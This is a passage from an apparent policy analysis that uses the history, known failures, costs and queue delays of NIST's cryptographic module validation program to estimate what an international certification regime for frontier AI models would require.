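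Commercial secrets cause a similar problem. CMVP vendors let officials in two countries read confidential reports, and the program's manual describes protecting this information as "paramount to the success and credibility" of the program. AI developers have been less willing to share evidence abroad. Anthropic, for example, would not give a British parliamentary committee METR's unredacted report. Governments can also block foreign testers. When the White House barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, the rule as described would have covered British government testers unless officials made an exception. Any joint certificate would first require a treaty or a standing license for foreign testers. Testers could also work at the developer's offices, so that the model's weights would not have to cross a border.

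Differences in law are easier to overcome, because governments can share a finding without agreeing on its consequences. The United States requires its agencies to use validated cryptography and Canada only recommends it, but both countries rely on the same certificate. Several countries could likewise sign a statement that a team of ten experts took six hours to defeat a model's safeguards. One could block the model, another could refuse to buy it for its departments, and a third could do nothing. Agreeing on a single pass mark would be much harder, because the EU requires assessments for certain uses of AI and the United States has no comparable federal law.

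China belongs neither to the AI network nor to the Common Criteria recognition arrangement. Its developers already need approval at home, but the network's members would be unlikely to recognize the political part of that approval. The CMVP shows that companies can use a program their country has not joined. The March 2026 list includes a module from xFusion, a Chinese server manufacturer, which could apply because the standard is public and open to any vendor. China also takes part in the ISO and IEC committees that write cryptography and AI standards, so it could help write a common test even if it never accepted a foreign certificate.

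However, a Chinese AI developer would have to reveal more than xFusion did if certification required access to unreleased models and internal records. American developers would be just as reluctant to show theirs to Chinese officials. Foreign institutes can test a model without the developer's help if its weights are public, but they can't see what the developer is training next.

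## What validation has caught, what it has missed and what it has cost

By mid-April 2026, the United States and Canada had issued more than 5,200 certificates, according to hackidle's *NIST CMVP API*, a copy of NIST's public data. The faults that laboratories found before certification and those that other people found afterwards are better evidence of whether testing made the modules safer, because the number of certificates doesn't show that.

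### Faults found before certification

In October 2002, Annabelle Lee, then the program's director, told a conference that 80 of 164 modules submitted for validation had security flaws, which involved physical security, random number generation or key handling. Lee also reported security flaws in 88 of 332 algorithm implementations, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002), and almost every product had mistakes in its documentation.

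NIST gave newer figures in two 2011 handouts, NIST's *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* and NIST's *ITL’s Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*.

| Share with security flaws | 2002 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | 49% | 61% |
| Algorithm implementations | 27% | 8% |

During testing, vendors corrected the flaws counted in the 2011 figures. NIST concluded that without the program, the federal government would have had less than an even chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography.

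The figures are good evidence that vendors submitted faulty modules even though they knew a laboratory would check them. NIST's conclusion goes further, and holds only if vendors would otherwise have sold the same modules unchanged. Some vendors would have found the faults themselves, and some may have left the checking to the laboratory because they were already paying for it. The published percentages also count a flaw that exposes every key the same as one that hardly matters.

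The trends are hard to interpret. Vendors may have learned to implement algorithms correctly because they knew what the tests would check. The higher figure for modules could mean that modules got worse, that FIPS 140-2 was stricter than its predecessor, or that laboratories examined them more closely.

It would help if NIST compared the number of flaws that researchers find after sale in certified products and in similar uncertified ones, though it would have to adjust for researchers paying more attention to popular products.

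NIST could also estimate how many flaws laboratories miss by having two of them test the same modules separately. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. The second laboratory has found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If its 15 flaws are also 60% of all the flaws, there are 25 in total. Together the laboratories have found 23, so about two remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because laboratories that follow the same list of tests tend to overlook the same flaws.

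### Faults that got through

*FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (808bits, 2026) names four serious flaws in validated modules, though the blog post still favors requiring validation for purchases. The table adds a fifth flaw, which came to light during the controversy over Dual EC, the random number generator that the NSA had promoted.

| Flaw | Made public | Certificates | Where the fault lay |
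|---|---|---|---|
| Dual EC | 2007 | FIPS 140-2, for modules that included it | In the approved standard |
| OpenSSL's Dual EC bug | 2013 | FIPS 140-2 | In a function that laboratories tested |
| ROCA | 2017 | Common Criteria; FIPS 140-2 for some devices | In key generation, which both programs cover |
| YubiKey FIPS | 2019 | FIPS 140-2 | In data left behind by a compulsory self-test |
| EUCLEAK | 2024 | Common Criteria; FIPS 140-2 for some devices | In a type of leak that only Common Criteria evaluators tested for |

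NIST approved the random number generator Dual EC in 2006. The generator uses two fixed points on a curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at each step. It multiplies Q by s and releases all but 16 bits of the result as random output, then multiplies P by s to get the next secret number. An attacker who knows a number d for which P = dQ can recover sQ from the output by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Because d(sQ) = sP, the attacker can then multiply sQ by d to get the next secret number and predict everything that follows.

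Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained this danger in August 2007, though they could not tell whether anyone knew d. NIST left Dual EC in its standard until after the leaks of September 2013, then advised against using it and announced its removal in April 2014. No laboratory could have failed a module for this fault, because the module was calculating what the standard required. Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL project wrote in December 2013 that a module had to use the standard's own P and Q to pass validation. A vendor that chose safer points would have lost its certificate.

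Marquess was also reporting a bug in OpenSSL's own validated module that kept Dual EC from producing numbers in ordinary use. The module had passed the algorithm tests and the laboratory's examination with this flaw. The bug did no harm, since anyone who had tried to use the function would have noticed.

ROCA was far more damaging. In October 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced that a library from the chipmaker Infineon produced weak RSA keys. An RSA public key is the product of two large secret prime numbers. To find primes quickly, Infineon's library considered only numbers of a special form, so a 256-bit prime had only about 100 bits of randomness. The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take one processor up to 100 years, or 1,000 processors about five weeks.

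Infineon's keys encrypted and decrypted correctly, so testing those functions would not have revealed the flaw, but a simple test of the keys themselves would have. Dividing an ordinary RSA public key by 11 can leave any remainder from 1 to 10, but these keys always left 1 or 10. The chance that 20 sound keys would all do this is 0.2^20, or about one in 95 trillion. Evaluators had approved the library under Common Criteria, and some devices that used it also had FIPS 140-2 certificates. In November 2017 Estonia suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards until their holders updated them.

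In the YubiKey case, a requirement of the standard contributed to the fault. A YubiKey is a small device for logging in, and its maker, Yubico, sells a FIPS version to government customers. At the time, the standard required a module to test itself whenever it was switched on. In some FIPS models, data from that self-test stayed in memory meant to hold fresh random numbers, so the first random numbers the device used were partly predictable.

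One common type of digital signature needs a new 256-bit random number each time, and up to 80 of those bits could be the same whenever the device restarted. An attacker who collected several such signatures might work out the private key. Yubico found the fault in March 2019, obtained a certificate for repaired firmware on 30 April, announced the problem in June and offered free replacements. Its uncertified models did not have the flaw, so for a few months they were more secure than the certified product.

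In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, an attack that exploited another Infineon library and also affected YubiKeys and many other products. The library took slightly different amounts of time to process different secret values, so Roche could recover a private key by measuring a chip's electromagnetic emissions. The attack required physical access to the device and about €11,000 of equipment. Yubico had already replaced the library in new firmware, but customers could not update YubiKeys they had bought.

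FIPS 140-2 did not require laboratories to test for such leaks, so the CMVP's laboratories were not at fault. Common Criteria evaluators test smart card chips for them, but according to Roche, the weakness went undetected through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels over 14 years. Adding a requirement to a standard therefore does not guarantee that testers will find every violation.

A more careful laboratory might have caught the OpenSSL bug, the ROCA keys and the YubiKey's leftover data, but it could not have stopped Dual EC without rejecting part of the standard.

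### How common later vulnerabilities are

Famous cases can't show how often certified products turn out to be vulnerable. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2024) studied this for Common Criteria in *sec-certs*. They trained software to match certificates with entries in the National Vulnerability Database and found that some security requirements are associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. Stricter requirements may have made those products safer, but vendors that accept them may also have been more careful to begin with.

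The project's *Chain of Trust* (2024) traced how certified products depend on each other. Among more than 5,000 certificates, it found about a dozen for components that at least 10% of all certified products rely on. A flaw in one of them can spread to many products, as ROCA and EUCLEAK did, because an evaluator of a finished product usually relies on the certificate of the chip inside it.

### Fees and laboratory bills

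In October 2016, NIST charged $6,000 to review a new module at the lowest security level. It now charges $16,000, and another $5,500 to review a new noise source. The 2020 fee schedule had no basic charge for reviewing the repair of a published vulnerability under FIPS 140-3, but NIST now charges $2,500. That is a small sum for most vendors, but it is odd to charge for the submissions that buyers need most.

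NIST's fees are a minor part of the total cost. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a FIPS 140-3 certificate can easily cost more than $200,000, including laboratory and consultant fees, and take 18 to 30 months. Algorithm testing can add more than $100,000. These are an analyst's estimates for hardware security modules, which are specialized devices that store cryptographic keys. Simple software should cost less to validate.

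Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, gives shorter times for software at the lowest level, with two to four months of testing and 13 to 15 months in all. Lawlor works for the testing laboratory Lightship Security and advises vendors to reuse validated open-source modules, draw the smallest usable boundary and not "blaze trails". The advice is sensible for a vendor in a hurry, but it means the process discourages new designs, including ones that might be more secure.

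Delay also harms users. Hurst notes that browsers already use encryption designed to resist quantum computers, but few validated modules include it, so a federal agency can get this protection later than someone browsing at home.

### Why the queue grew and then shrank

Most of the delay comes from waiting rather than review. Amazon's Nitro Card Security Engine spent 377 days on the public list before it reached finalization in June 2026, according to sec-certs. It waited for a reviewer for 329 of those days, and the review and exchange of comments took the other 48.

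The figures for all modules in process come from Lawlor, hackidle, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) and NIST.

| Date | Modules in process |
|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 236 |
| Mid-April 2026 | 331 |
| 28 June 2026 | 295 |
| 30 November 2026 | 181 |

The number of modules waiting for a reviewer fell even faster, from at least 60 in late June to 13 at the end of November. Four of those 13 belonged to one maker of storage drives, SK hynix, and had entry dates from 2025. Most of the others had joined the queue in November.

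The queue shrank largely because the program began to issue certificates much faster. Lawlor counted only seven in August and September 2025. The governments' consolidated certificate for March 2026 covered 17 modules. The Go module had certificate 5247 by May, and the newest certificate in late November was number 5605, which implies about 50 a month. Some of these may be rebranded copies of existing modules, which take less work.

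It is less clear how the program sped up. Lawlor put its staff at about 15 people and said the program was growing while its resources shrank. In October 2025, officials told laboratories that they would do "focused reviews" of some modules, such as software at the lowest security level. They expected the wait to fall to six months by the end of the year and the queue to disappear by the middle of 2026. They missed the second target, but the queue was nearly gone by November.

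If focused reviews account for the improvement, the program gained some of its speed by checking less. That can be reasonable for simple software from an experienced laboratory, but buyers can't tell from the number of certificates issued that less was checked. Other factors may have contributed too, and the public lists don't show how much each one mattered. NIST renamed its review stages in March 2026, and its current process includes a quick check that sends poor reports back early. Vendors may also have hurried to submit modules before FIPS 140-2 certificates retired in September, leaving fewer to submit afterwards.

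Recent submissions have moved faster. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, reports that SafeLogic's laboratory submitted its new module on 19 May. By 18 November it had reached the stage for resolving comments, while Amazon's module had waited almost 11 months just for a reviewer.

The shorter queue has not yet given buyers more choice. The number of active modules fell from 1,084 in mid-April, by hackidle's count, to 771 in late November because many FIPS 140-2 certificates had been retired.

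### Interim certificates and automated checks

The program had tried to clear an earlier backlog by reviewing less. It began accepting FIPS 140-3 modules for review in 2022, but had validated only 19 by the time the certification consultancy Corsec wrote *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. The program proposed provisional certificates for modules submitted before January 2024, then met with vendors and laboratories to revise the plan.

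In June 2024 the program began issuing two-year interim certificates. These provide less assurance because officials reviewed the modules less rigorously, according to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*. Buyers therefore had to rely more on the laboratory, which the vendor had chosen and paid. The certificates' shorter term limited how long a module approved by mistake could stay certified.

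atsec described the queue as "much improved" by late 2024, when the program was preparing to return to five-year certificates. A year later, Lawlor said the measure had not significantly shortened waiting times. Both may be right, since clearing a backlog once does not help for long if new modules keep arriving faster than officials can review them. Interim certificates also postpone work, because they began to expire in mid-2026 and a vendor that wants to stay on the Active list needs another review.

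In the longer term, NIST is relying on automation to reduce delays. Celi and colleagues attribute delays of up to two years to limited staff, incomplete submissions and unclear documents. Under the new system, a laboratory describes the module to a NIST server, which lists the checks that apply to it. The laboratory can send its evidence in parts, and the server immediately flags missing or inconsistent information that a reviewer might otherwise notice months later. NIST's software also builds the security policy from a standard template.

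NIST tested this approach on a demonstration server and was adding it to the working program in 2026. atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* announced a conference session that April on how to adopt it. A person will still check that each submission makes sense, for example that a laboratory hasn't submitted a network switch as a software module.

The server can detect when a laboratory has left out a test result, but not when it has invented one. The project has also concentrated on first-time submissions and left vulnerability repairs, where delay is most dangerous, for later.

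An earlier status report by Celi and colleagues describes a larger change that would let accredited organizations test their own products and send the results directly to NIST. That would save time but remove the independent laboratory from the process.

### How much reviewing AI would need

An AI certification program would review far fewer products than the CMVP, but each review would be harder. The estimate below uses assumed numbers, guided by two figures from actual experience.

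Suppose ten leading developers each release four new models and five major updates a year. The figure for updates is based on OpenAI, which made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The authority would receive 90 submissions a year. At its recent pace, the CMVP issues that many certificates in about two months.

METR's investigation of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took the equivalent of two and a half people about 11 weeks, or 28 person-weeks, and it concentrated on one question. Suppose government reviewers needed 24 person-weeks for a new model and eight for an update:

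- New models: 40 × 24 = 960 person-weeks
- Updates: 50 × 8 = 400 person-weeks
- Total: 1,360 person-weeks, or about 30 people working 45 weeks a year

That is twice Lawlor's estimate of the CMVP's staff, for less than a sixth as many certificates. The figure leaves out the laboratories, which would need many more people to run the tests. Hiring 30 reviewers would cost little compared with developing frontier models, but the authority would compete for them with developers and the few organizations that already test AI.

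The time each review takes matters as much as the number of reviewers. A developer that finishes four models a year has a new one about every 13 weeks.

| Time from submission to certificate | Position when the certificate arrives |
|---|---|
| 30 days, the limit in the June 2026 executive order | The next model is almost nine weeks away |
| 12 weeks | The next model is one week away |
| 6 months | The developer has finished two newer models |
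| 14 months, typical of the CMVP in 2025 | The developer has finished four newer models |

If developers had to wait for approval, a 12-week review would delay every model by 12 weeks, but it would not reduce the number released each year as long as the authority could review several at once. A 14-month review would keep customers four generations behind the developer's newest model. The developer's staff might use the newer models during the review, so a slow program could widen the gap between the models the public has and those the company has.

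A small shortage of reviewers would lengthen the wait each year. If the authority could finish only 75 of the 90 submissions each year, 30 would be waiting after two years, and a new submission would wait almost five months for review to begin. Political events could also interrupt the work. A module can't enter review until NIST has received its fee, and during the US government shutdown of October 2025, according to Lawlor, the CMVP's reviewers counted as essential but the staff who processed fees did not. A similar interruption in a compulsory AI program could stop every release in the country.

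The estimate depends most on what counts as a major update. If each of the ten developers also changed a safety filter every week and the authority reviewed every change, it would receive another 520 submissions a year. Its total would then roughly equal the number of certificates the CMVP now issues, so it would have to leave most filter changes to laboratories or automated tests.
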